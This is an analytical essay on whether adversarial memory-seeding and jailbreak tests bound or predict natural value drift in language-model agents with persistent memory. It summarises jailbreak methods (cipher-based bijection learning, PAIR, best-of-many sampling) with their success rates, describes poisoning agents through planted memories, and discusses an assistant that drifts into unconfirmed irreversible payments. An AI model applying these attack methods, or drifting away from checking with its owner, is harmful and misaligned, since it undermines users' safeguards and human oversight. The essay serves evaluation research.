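# Whether adversarial susceptibility to value change predicts drift arising without an adversary

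## Value drift in AI agents and two ways to test for it

Value drift is a lasting change in what an AI agent's choices favour that results from its experience after deployment. An assistant that at first checked with its owner before spending money, but mostly stopped checking after some months of work, has drifted, even if nobody retrained it. Researchers can try to provoke such a change and measure how far the agent moves. It is less clear whether the result predicts how far the same agent will move in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to change it. That depends on how agents remember, how researchers measure the change, and what they mean by "predict".

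### How memory changes an agent whose model stays the same

These agents run on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more of it. A language-model agent is such a model connected to an environment it can affect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) repeats the usual description of an agent as something that observes its environment, reasons about it and acts in it. The agent acts mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a request to send an email or pay an invoice.

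A language model by itself retains nothing from one use to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and they stay fixed while people use it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe agents without an added memory mechanism as stateless. Persistent memory adds notes, transcripts or files that an agent carries from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents how this works for agents that run on the company's Claude models. Each session starts with an empty context (the text the model has in front of it), but a developer can attach a folder of text documents, which the agent reads and edits with ordinary file tools. Later sessions can read what the agent wrote there, and several sessions can share one folder. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, also keeps notes on the corrections and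 preferences it encounters. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, this feature is on by default, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes load at the start of every conversation. Because the notes load as context, they influence the agent but are not enforced as rules.

Lam and colleagues write the agent's behaviour as π_θ(a | o, M), the probability of action a given the weights θ, the current observation o and the memory M. In the agents just described, θ is constant and M grows, so the same request can produce a different action in June than in January.

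*Layered Mutability*, a 2026 study of agents that modify themselves, shows that the change is in the agent's stored text. If the experimenter restores the agent's original self-description and empties its memory, the model receives exactly the input it received at the start, so drift is zero by construction, apart from random variation in the model's sampling. Stored text can have a large effect even when its source material is sound. In the experiments behind *Useful memories become faulty*, GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote correct puzzle solutions into general lessons for its own later use, then failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory. This is a loss of skill rather than direct evidence about values, but it happened without any change to the model.

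Safety testing has mostly assumed that a model stays fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a practice in which evaluators test a model, users get the same model, and the result is assumed to hold until the developer ships an update. With persistent memory, people use the model plus whatever text has accumulated. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that default memory settings, system instructions and access to information can all change how a fixed model behaves across sessions, and recommends testing the configuration people actually use.

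### Measuring drift

An agent's history is everything it has read, done and stored up to the moment someone measures it. To measure drift, a researcher needs a behaviour to count, a fixed set of test cases, and two measurements, one before the history and one after. If p(h) is the rate of the behaviour after history h, and p₀ the rate with no history, then the drift is

D(h) = p(h) − p₀.

Suppose a company gives an AI accounts assistant its incoming invoices, a way to pay them and a folder for notes. The measured value is how often the assistant makes an irreversible payment without asking. On a fixed set of test invoices, the rate is 1% at the start. If it is 4% on the same invoices after six months of work, the assistant has drifted by three percentage points.

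Asking the assistant about its policy would be easier, but its answer can differ from what it does. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task, and also recorded which tools the models chose when each choice implied a position. After a debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%, but the two models changed their tool choices at nearly the same rate, 40.6% and 40.0%. A researcher who had only asked questions would have concluded that GPT-5 was more than twice as changeable as Claude 4 Sonnet.

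The format of the questions also affects the results. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the options they picked in written dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". When the dilemmas allowed those answers as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they chose the neutral option so often. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to use the same question format both times, or a change of format could be mistaken for a change of values. The accounts assistant may also say in both January and July that it always confirms large payments, but how often it does so has to be measured from the payments it handles.

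Value drift is natural when it arises in ordinary use, with nobody trying to cause it, and induced when someone, whether an attacker or an experimenter, causes it on purpose. Lam and colleagues similarly separate intrinsic drift from extrinsic threats such as planted memories, and Geng and colleagues separate tasks in which another model tries to persuade the model being tested from tasks such as reading and research. Because the distinction depends on purpose, the same content can cause either kind of drift. Suppose a colleague, in good faith, leaves the accounts assistant an outdated note saying that a certain supplier never needs checking. Any drift that results is natural, but it would be induced if a fraudster had planted the same note.

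Researchers expect natural value change to come by several routes. One is uncurated experience. Developers choose what a model trains on, but nobody selects a deployed agent's work with its values in mind. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay by researchers at the AI safety group Aether, compares the agent to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. Another route is reflection, in which an agent with conflicting goals may rank them and store the ranking. A stored belief can have a similar effect without changing the values themselves. In Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, for example, an agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and from then on applies its old commitment to helping people quite differently. Finally, values may spread between agents through shared memory.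 *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2025, argues that values which favour gaining long-term influence would spread especially well because they give an agent a motive to pass them on. Redwood called the risk speculative at the time and had no clear concrete example.

### Seeding memories

A seeded memory is one that an experimenter writes into an agent's memory store to see how much it changes the agent's behaviour. The experimenter sets a task and compares how the agent behaves with and without the seeded memories. For the accounts assistant, these might be half a dozen notes about how much the owner hates interruptions.

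Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built 105 scenarios of this kind. Each combines a professional task with five or six slanted memories from the user's private life that should have no bearing on it. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. Every scenario runs with no memories, with neutral memories of matching length and detail, and with the slanted memories. The score is the share of critical settings that move from their no-memory value to a worse one. Subtracting the neutral score from the slanted score, Δ = r_b − r_n, removes any effect of merely having memories in view.

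The scenarios are designed to be severe. One model wrote them, a second model attempted them, a judge graded the shift, and the first model revised them over four attempts to make the shift as large as possible. The result therefore comes close to measuring susceptibility, meaning how far an agent's behaviour moves under the strongest pressure a test applies. Other designs dilute the pressure. *MemEvoBench* (2026), for instance, mixes misleading memories with benign ones over several rounds of interaction.

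All this takes little compute. At five trials per condition, the 105 scenarios come to 1,575 tool calls for each model. An experimenter can run the scenarios before release and change one memory at a time to see which memories matter. Commercial memory systems already support the procedure. Anthropic, for example, lets developers load a memory store before any session begins and restore earlier versions afterwards.

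The experimenter cannot easily reproduce the process that creates real memories. Redwood Research points out that a synthetic memory store can match a real one in size and still lack the long causal chain behind it, including the selection that decides which memories survive. For example, the accounts assistant's notes in month six might say that small suppliers need no confirmation. The assistant could have written this because it skipped a question in month two, nobody objected, and it recorded the omission as accepted practice. An experimenter can plant the same note only if they think of it.

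### Letting work accumulate

The alternative is to give the agent ordinary work, let it write its own memories, and measure it at intervals. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) build the memory from the first ℓ interactions in a stream, freeze a copy, and run a fixed set of test requests against it in read-only mode, so the tests don't change the memory. They repeat this for larger ℓ, and also have the same model answer every request with no memory.

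The comparison with a memoryless agent is essential. When the researchers ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, between January 2000 and August 2001, violations such as leaked private information accumulated over time, both with and without memory. Part of the rise came from the mail, which was becoming more sensitive as Enron headed for collapse. So the researchers count a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something in the agent's memory. The experiment measured safety violations rather than values, but the same design would work for the accounts assistant, which could process the same test invoices every month, once with a copy of its notes and once with an empty folder.

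An accumulation test observes natural drift directly if the work is realistic, and it doesn't require testers to guess which memories will matter. It is slow, though, and each run covers only one history. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* lists conditions that testers ought to vary, including repetition, the order of disclosures, pauses between sessions and changes of topic, and varying each one multiplies the number of runs. Simulated users can shorten the test. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should study how a system's behaviour changes over time, and propose test environments with many sessions, in which the system meets either adversarial inputs or emulated users. According to the summary in *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, they also warn that small differences in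 input may grow exponentially, and that the runs an evaluator observes may show only some of the patterns into which a system can settle. Repeating the audit during deployment would help, but Redwood Research notes that the auditing team may by then be busy with the next model.

An adversarial test could spare the company the months of waiting. Suppose the most damaging notes an experimenter can devise raise the accounts assistant's rate from 1% to 5%. Ordinary invoices, which nobody selected for their effect on the assistant, should then raise it by less. This inference holds only under certain conditions, mainly that the test includes something at least as damaging as anything ordinary use can produce.

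### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that induced drift predicts natural drift can mean three different things, and each calls for different evidence.

- **It sets a ceiling.** A ceiling is the largest drift that any history in a stated set could produce. In this sense the largest D(h) that seeded memories achieve is at least as large as D(h) for every ordinary history. The claim concerns one agent at a time, and a single ordinary history with a larger drift refutes it.
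- **It ranks models.** The model that moves further under seeded memories also moves further in ordinary use. This is a claim about order across several models, and it can be true even if the sizes of the two drifts have little to do with each other.
- **It shares a cause.** The same process inside the agent produces both kinds of drift. The best evidence is an intervention: remove the suspected cause and see whether both shrink.

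A study can support one of these claims and refute another. Suppose the company tries its accounts assistant on two models, A and B, both starting at 1%. Seeded memories raise A to 20% and B to 10%. After six months of ordinary work, A is at 2% and B is at 6%. Both models stayed below the ceiling set by their seeded results, but a company that chose B for its better test result would have picked the model that drifted more. If the seeded results were instead 3% for A and 5% for B, and the six-month results were 6% and 10%, the test would have ranked the models correctly, but both would have exceeded their ceilings.

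Even if both kinds of drift have the same cause, the assistant that is more susceptible to an adversary may not be the one that drifts more without one. Both kinds might arise because an assistant treats remarks about its owner's impatience as permission to skip a question. Deleting such remarks would then reduce both. But assistant A might be easily swayed by such a remark and seldom write one down, while assistant B is harder to sway but writes many of them in its folder.

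The figures from Geng and colleagues show a reversal of this type. Under ten rounds of persuasion by another model, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 27.2%. After reading long texts, with nobody arguing for a position, GPT-5 changed 13.5% and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 18.4%. Persuasion changed each model more than reading did, which is consistent with persuasion setting a ceiling, but the model that changed more under persuasion changed less after reading. The persuasion trials used questions about safety and morality and the reading trials used political ones, so the difference in topics may explain some of the reversal.

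## When a worst-case test bounds natural drift

A few planted notes can stand in for months of work because of a simple fact about maxima. Let D(h) be the drift after history h, as before. Let N be the set of histories that ordinary use can produce, and A the set of histories that an adversary may write. If every history in N also belongs to A, then

max{D(h) : h ∈ N} ≤ max{D(h) : h ∈ A}.

The maximum on the right ranges over everything in A, which includes the worst natural history. The proof needs no assumption about how the agent works or what the adversary wants.

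The same reasoning appears in image recognition. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that a classifier's robustness to the worst perturbation in a well-defined set is a lower bound on its robustness to every perturbation in that set. Maloyan (2026) gives a version for average harm to language models in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. An adversary who can pick the best attack separately for each input does at least as much harm on average as any fixed mixture of attacks from the same set.

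An adversary who can choose a different note for each input has more power than a test needs to bound drift. Suppose one note makes the accounts assistant pay 30 out of 100 test invoices without asking, and another note makes it pay a different 30. An adversary who could switch notes between invoices would reach 60%. But the assistant carries the same folder to every invoice, so if the folder holds only one of these notes, the rate can't exceed 30%. In that case, 60% is a valid upper bound but higher than necessary. A folder with both notes is a different history, and the tester has to test it separately to learn its effect.

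The inequality applies to a real agent only if the adversary's set of histories includes the natural ones, the search finds the maximum, both tests measure the same outcome over the same period, and the agent behaves the same way in the test as in use.

### What the adversary may write

A seeded-memory test usually covers much less than ordinary use produces. Dabas and colleagues use five or six memories in each scenario. After six months, the accounts assistant may have hundreds of notes, many of which it wrote itself, in an order no experimenter chose. The largest value change found across all six-note folders does not bound the change this longer history could cause, and many weak influences may add up to more than one strong one. The type of material also matters. *MemEvoBench* includes biased feedback and noisy tool results alongside misleading memories. An adversary who can only write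 notes cannot reproduce a common office problem such as a supplier database that keeps returning the wrong record.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the extreme case, in which a model does harm only on a certain region of inputs that the test almost never samples and users almost always do. The model could then pass the test and still do harm in nearly every real conversation. Kaur also compared two standard collections of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based similarity measure, the attack prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. We therefore can't assume that a fixed list of attack prompts covers ordinary queries, though the comparison doesn't show that ordinary queries do more damage.

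Even a tester who can make many kinds of changes may be unable to check whether they include all the changes that could arise naturally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that, for most natural corruptions of images, researchers have no mathematical description of the set of plausible changes. The notes that accumulate in an office are no easier to describe.

The argument requires only that, for each natural history, A contains some history that is at least as damaging. This is a weaker condition than strict containment. Engineers rely on it when they design a building to carry several times its expected load, and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) proposes the same approach for language models. It works for buildings because loads lie on a scale, so a floor that holds ten tonnes also holds five. Memories have no obvious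 scale like this. An instruction to stop asking questions looks stronger than a record of forty approved payments to one supplier, but the assistant might treat the instruction as suspicious and the record as normal practice.

Researchers can test whether a more powerful adversary does at least as much as a weaker one. Che and colleagues took 65 versions of a small Llama model that developers had trained to forget hazardous biology, and tried to recover the knowledge. Five attacks worked through the prompt, and six altered the model's weights or internal activations. The better of two attacks that briefly retrained the model recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It did so on 60 of the 65 when compared with prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had withheld from most of the team. These results are good evidence for a practical ceiling, but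 the ceiling is a regularity in the data that does not follow from the inequality, and it failed on five models against the withheld attacks.

### The worst attack found and the worst attack possible

If A contains every natural history, the largest drift that any history in A produces is an upper bound on natural drift. But a real search tries only some of A, so the largest drift it finds is only a lower bound on that maximum.

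Suppose a team's best attack raises the assistant's rate of unconfirmed payments from 1% to 40%. A better-chosen set of notes, which the team didn't find, would raise it to 70%, and one customer's ordinary history raises it to 55%. The inequality holds because 55% is below 70%, but the team reported 40% as the ceiling, and ordinary use exceeded it.

Nobody can rule this out by testing every input because, as Che and colleagues observe, there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. Maloyan warns that sampling pairs of inputs can underestimate a system's sensitivity, since the largest ratio of output change to input change in a sample never exceeds the true maximum. Maloyan's thesis does prove an upper bound on vulnerability, but only for a deterministic decision rule and for attacks that stay within a small distance of the original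 input. The bound would not cover a notes folder that starts empty and fills up over half a year, because that change is too large.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much a tester can miss. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. One method, bijection learning, teaches the model a cipher through worked examples and then poses the harmful request in that cipher. They tested 36 settings of this method, varying the cipher and the number of examples. They also tested nine settings of PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. They used the same 100 harmful requests for every setting.

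| Attack and target model | Best single setting | At least one setting succeeds | Mean of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% | 2.7% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% | 7.1% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% | 15.9% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% | 39.7% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% | 51.6% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, a tester who reported only the best setting would have missed 26 requests that succeeded under other settings of the same attack. The combined figure uses the best setting for each request, so no single setting achieves it. The good settings were also hard to guess. On Mistral-7B, the most successful "cipher" left every letter unchanged, and the success rates of the three strongest ciphers fell from 17–28% with one worked example to zero with two or more.

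Automated search can reduce the shortfall. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. They reached a 100% success rate on part of a standard set of harmful requests, which leaves no shortfall on that part. Rare behaviours are harder to find, because a search that almost never succeeds gets almost no signal about where to look next. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a technique that supplies a smoother signal, built on a quantity called the propensity bound. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, in a description of the research lab Transluce, describes this quantity as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a given description. A lower bound can't serve as a ceiling, because the model may show the behaviour more often or more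 strongly than the bound indicates.

### The same outcome over the same period

For a worst-case test to bound natural drift, both tests must measure the same event. For example, how often the accounts assistant pays fraudulent invoices in a seeded test doesn't bound how often it pays genuine ones without asking.

The two measurements also need the same baseline. Dabas and colleagues use an agent with neutral memories as theirs. Neutral memories worsened 5% to 12% of the critical settings, depending on the model, while slanted memories worsened 38% to 83%. If the company's monthly audit instead compares the assistant with one whose memory folder is empty, the effect of having any memories at all counts towards natural drift but not towards the ceiling. Timing can cause a similar mismatch. A seeded test usually measures the agent straight after the planting, so drift measured in month six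 can exceed the test's figure without contradicting it.

The number of opportunities matters too. If each invoice has a 1% chance of going through unconfirmed, the chance that at least one of 392 will is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A ceiling on the rate per invoice therefore doesn't cap the company's chance of at least one unconfirmed payment during the year at the same level.

Finally, the agent has to respond to planted notes as it would to real ones. Models sometimes recognise a test, and if an assistant becomes more careful when it does, the test will underestimate its maximum drift.

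The possible errors can be put into one inequality. Let B be the largest drift the search found, and s the amount by which the true maximum over A exceeds B. Let c be the amount by which the worst natural history outside A exceeds that maximum, or zero if none does. Let t be the most by which any natural history moves the agent further in use than it would in a test. With outcomes and periods matched,

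natural drift ≤ B + s + c + t.

The experiment yields only B, which is the full bound only if s, c and t are all zero. In the example above, B is 39 percentage points (from 1% to 40%) and s is 30, so the bound is 69 points even if c and t are zero.

### Ceilings too high to be useful

An optimised search may settle on notes that no colleague would write, such as strings of nonsense characters or instructions in an invented code. Including these in A does not invalidate the bound on ordinary histories, because adding histories can raise the maximum but never lower it. It can, however, make the bound too loose to be worth testing for. If some nonsense string makes the assistant pay 95% of invoices without asking, the company learns only that ordinary use will leave the rate at or below 95%.

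A worst-case bound can be far above the value it bounds. One of the models that Che and colleagues tested answered 26% of hazardous biology questions correctly after its forgetting procedure, close to what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, and the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. The internal attack's result is a correct upper bound on the prompt attack's result, but it is 38 points higher. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a comparable gap in image classification, where the random noise needed to fool a classifier is larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of values in the image.

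A peak result is also a poor guide to typical cases. In the bijection experiments of Maple and colleagues, the best setting succeeded five to seven times as often as the average one. Ordinary work doesn't resemble the best setting or a random draw from an attacker's settings, but nobody selects it to cause damage, so there is no reason to expect results near the peak.

A low result is therefore more informative about natural drift than a high one. If a strong search moves the accounts assistant only from 1% to 3%, and the terms s, c and t are small, natural drift can only be small. If the search moves it to 70%, natural drift could be 69 points or zero.

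### How much evidence each result carries

Kaur offers a way to put numbers on this difference. The setting is a test that should separate two hypotheses about a model: H₁, that its risk is elevated, and H₀, that its risk is acceptable. Let q₁ be the probability that the test procedure produces harm if H₁ is true, and q₀ the probability that it does so if H₀ is true. When the procedure runs and produces no harm, the evidence in bits is

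|log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))|.

One bit of evidence changes the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of two, and bits from independent runs add up. If an attack succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones (q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.1), a single failed attack provides 3.17 bits, which shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts that each draw harm from a risky model once in a thousand times, and from an acceptable model half as often, would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide the same evidence. If q₁ = q₀ = 0.9, a failed attack provides no evidence, because it is equally likely with either kind of model.

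Kaur's hypotheses concern safe and unsafe models, and the paper does not discuss value drift. The formula still applies if H₁ is "this agent will drift in ordinary use" and H₀ is "it will not". An attack succeeds when seeded memories move the agent past some threshold, and the test's discrimination is the difference in success rate between agents that will drift and agents that will not. By the same reasoning, a successful attack carries |log₂(q₁/q₀)| bits. The rates below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for natural drift.

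| q₁ (agents that will drift) | q₀ (agents that will not) | Bits if the attack fails | Bits if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 3.91 | 0.22 |

In the row with 0.90 and 0.85, if the accounts assistant is as likely to drift as not before the test, a successful attack raises the probability of drift from 50% to 51.4%, and a failed attack lowers it to 40%. In the last row, where the attack almost always succeeds against an agent that will drift, a failure lowers the probability to about 6%, but a success raises it only to about 54%.

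The ceiling argument is the limiting case in which q₁ = 1. If all its conditions hold, any agent that would cross the threshold in ordinary use also crosses it under the worst attack, so a failed attack rules out natural drift of that size. How much evidence a successful attack provides for natural drift then depends only on q₀. A more powerful adversary pushes more of the agents that would not have drifted on their own past the threshold, which raises q₀ towards 1 and makes each success less informative.

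This evidence is easy to overcount. If an expert tries a hundred notes, writing each one in light of how the last one did, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. At the rates in the second row, counting the notes separately would turn 0.58 bits into 58. Even a clean result on many independent cases has limited precision. Kaur calculates that no failures in 520 such cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 0.57%.

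The rates are harder to obtain. Kaur would estimate q₁ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the property in question. For natural drift, the positive control would be an agent that ordinary work has already changed. Estimating q₀ requires agents that did similar work and did not change. Finding both kinds requires running the slow test on a fair number of agents before the fast one can replace it.

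### Comparing attack success across models

All this concerns one agent at a time, but companies also use adversarial tests to choose between models, usually by comparing attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. They ask that the quantities behind the rates be worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and that each rate accurately measure its quantity (measurement validity).

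One published comparison breaks the first requirement. It reported an 89% success rate for an attack called Generation Exploitation on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an older method. The new attack drew 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the older method drew only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each request, unaltered, 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model with the randomness of the output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

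Judges cause the other problem. A judge here is usually a second model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. If the true harm rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from one system, and 90% and 30% from the other. It isn't only a theoretical worry, since the developers of one jailbreak reported that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

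The test cases can be invalid too. One set of supposedly harmful requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. A test with seeded memories would be invalid in a similar way if it counted a change as drift for the worse when the memory gave the agent a good reason to change.

Memory tests can also misrank models when search effort is unequal. An experimenter who refines notes against model A and then reuses them on model B has searched harder on A. Suppose these notes move A by 20 points and B by 10, but the strongest possible notes would move A by 25 and B by 60. The test would wrongly rank A as more susceptible than B, regardless of whether susceptibility predicts natural drift.

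This criticism applies most strongly to the claim that induced drift ranks models. A ceiling on natural drift requires only that the two tests on one agent agree with each other. A single successful attack also remains what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", because it shows that some history can change this agent's values, regardless of the rates for other models.

### Restricting the adversary to realistic histories

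If a worst-case bound is too high to be useful, a tester can lower it by forbidding the adversary anything that looks unnatural. The maximum over this smaller set of histories is never higher than the original, but it no longer applies to the excluded histories.

How much the ceiling falls depends on the restriction. Text can look ordinary and still be an extreme choice among ordinary-looking texts. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) required attacks to pass a filter that measures how unusual a text's pairs of neighbouring tokens are compared with a trillion tokens of existing text. They set the filter to pass 99.9% of natural text and adapted five known attacks to get through it. The strongest attack's average success rate across ten models fell only from 89% to 82%, and the largest drop on any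 one model was from 82% to 63%. The experiment covered single exchanges with a chatbot, so it doesn't show what a filter would do to a folder of memories. Li and colleagues' prompts were also readable by people, and they reached 100% on their subset.

Even this loose filter reduces coverage. If each message has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing it, a history of 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of containing at least one that the adversary could not have written. Most such messages will be harmless, like a garbled attachment. But the ceiling does not cover the histories that contain them, so the tester needs some other reason to believe that these messages do no special damage.

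A stricter test would let the adversary choose which of the company's real invoices and emails the accounts assistant sees, and in what order, but not write anything new. The resulting bound on drift would cover any history of the same length drawn from that archive, but not mail that arrives later. It would probably be well below the bound for invented notes. Few items in the archive would strongly shift the assistant's values, so the bound would depend mostly on how weak influences combine.

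## How many weak pushes add up

Natural drift could build up from a thousand experiences that each change an agent very little. If those small changes tend to go in the same direction, their total could exceed the effect of half a dozen planted notes, even though no single experience resembles an attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes such drift as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any one step.

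### Adding pushes in log-odds

A push is the small change in behaviour that one experience causes. Percentage points are a poor unit for adding pushes, because a rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. Log-odds work better because they can take any value. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. The accounts assistant starts by paying 1% of test invoices without asking, so the odds are 1 to 99 and the log-odds are about −4.6.

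A push of 0.01 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.01 and moves the rate from 1% to about 1.01%. A tester would need about 16 million test invoices in each condition to detect that single push at the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power).

Now let the assistant have n experiences. Each causes a push with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two pushes have correlation ρ. If ρ = 0, one push gives no information about the direction of the next. If ρ = 1, all the pushes in a history are the same. The total shift has

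mean = nμ

variance = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The term nσ² is the sum of the variances of the individual pushes. The other term is the sum of the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ².

The table uses n = 1,000, σ = 0.01 and μ = 0, so the pushes have no preferred direction on average. It gives the typical shift (one standard deviation of the total) for three illustrative values of ρ. The last column shows the rate that results when the shift from 1,000 pushes raises a starting rate of 1%.

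| Correlation ρ | Typical shift after 100 pushes | Typical shift after 1,000 pushes | Rate after 1,000 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.18 | 19.5% |

A single seeded memory worth 2 units of log-odds would raise the rate from 1% to about 7%. This is a much larger shift than 1,000 independent pushes typically produce, but much smaller than the shift from 1,000 pushes with a correlation of 0.1, which typically raise the rate to roughly 20%. If the totals follow a normal distribution, about one in four histories with correlated pushes would move the assistant further towards unconfirmed payments than the seeded memory does, compared with fewer than one in a billion histories with independent pushes.

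### Why pushes might be correlated

The effect of even a weak correlation, such as 0.1, grows with the length of the history. One can think of each push as the sum of a part shared by all the pushes in an office and a part specific to the experience. The shared part is the same in every push, so its total over n pushes grows in proportion to n, while the specific parts mostly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of n. At ρ = 0.1 the shared part is typically about 0.0032 per push, which adds up to about 3.2 over a thousand pushes.

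Within one office, then, correlated pushes look like a steady bias. The bias may be towards fewer confirmations in one office and more in another, so μ can be zero across all the company's customers even when most individual assistants drift a long way.

Such a bias could come from the owner's feedback. An owner who complains about interruptions, but never notices the unconfirmed payments that turn out fine, pushes the assistant in the same direction every week. Rewriting can add another bias if its errors all go the same way. In an invented example from Lam and colleagues, a user likes mildly spicy food. Successive summaries turn this into a liking for spicy food and then a love of very spicy food, until the agent recommends ghost pepper wings.

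The same model also writes all the notes, and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures. The experiment compared two agents on one task, not one agent over time, so it doesn't give a value for ρ. But it does cast doubt on assuming by default that the notes one model writes about similar work are independent.

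### A pull back towards the starting point

The calculation so far assumes that nothing opposes the pushes. With ρ = 0.1, 10,000 pushes would typically produce a shift of more than 30 units, enough to take any ordinary rate to practically 0% or 100%. Real agents have some protection against this because their original instructions reload every session, owners correct mistakes, and old notes drop out of use.

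A simple way to include these influences is to assume that each experience removes a fraction k of the accumulated shift x and adds a push μ:

x(t + 1) = (1 − k)x(t) + μ.

The shift stops changing when x(t + 1) = x(t), which gives kx = μ and therefore x = μ/k. An agent that starts at zero approaches this level along the curve

x(t) = (μ/k)(1 − (1 − k)^t).

In an office with a bias of 0.0032 per push and no pull, the assistant's rate reaches 20% after 1,000 pushes. With k = 0.01, the shift levels off at 0.32 and the rate at 1.4%. With k = 0.001, the shift eventually levels off at 3.2, but it has reached only 2.0 after 1,000 pushes, so the company would find a rate of about 7% and still rising.

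A pull limits drift but doesn't necessarily keep it small. The limit depends on the ratio of the bias to the pull, so halving the pull raises it as much as doubling the bias does.

### Telling growth, levelling off and jumps apart

These processes can look alike in a short run. After 100 pushes of 0.0032, the shift is 0.32 with no pull and 0.30 with k = 0.001. No practical test could distinguish the two, although the drift will continue without the pull and level off with it.

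Longer runs with repeated checkpoints, like those of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, can distinguish steady growth, which adds the same amount of log-odds between evenly spaced checkpoints, from drift that is levelling off, which adds less each time. Steady growth can look like acceleration when plotted as percentages, because equal steps of one log-odds unit take a 1% rate to 2.7%, 6.9% and 16.9%.

Researchers can also give many copies of an agent separate histories and compare how far apart the copies end up. Making the histories four times longer doubles the spread in log-odds if the pushes are independent and nearly quadruples it if a bias shared within each history dominates. Researchers can't measure this spread from a single run, which contains only one office's bias.

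A researcher can measure the pull directly by displacing the agent and watching whether it comes back. If a seeded memory shifts the accounts assistant by 2 units and k = 0.01, only 0.73 units of the shift remain after 100 ordinary experiences, whereas all 2 would remain without a pull. This test gives information about natural drift even if the seeded memory's immediate effect is a poor upper bound on that drift.

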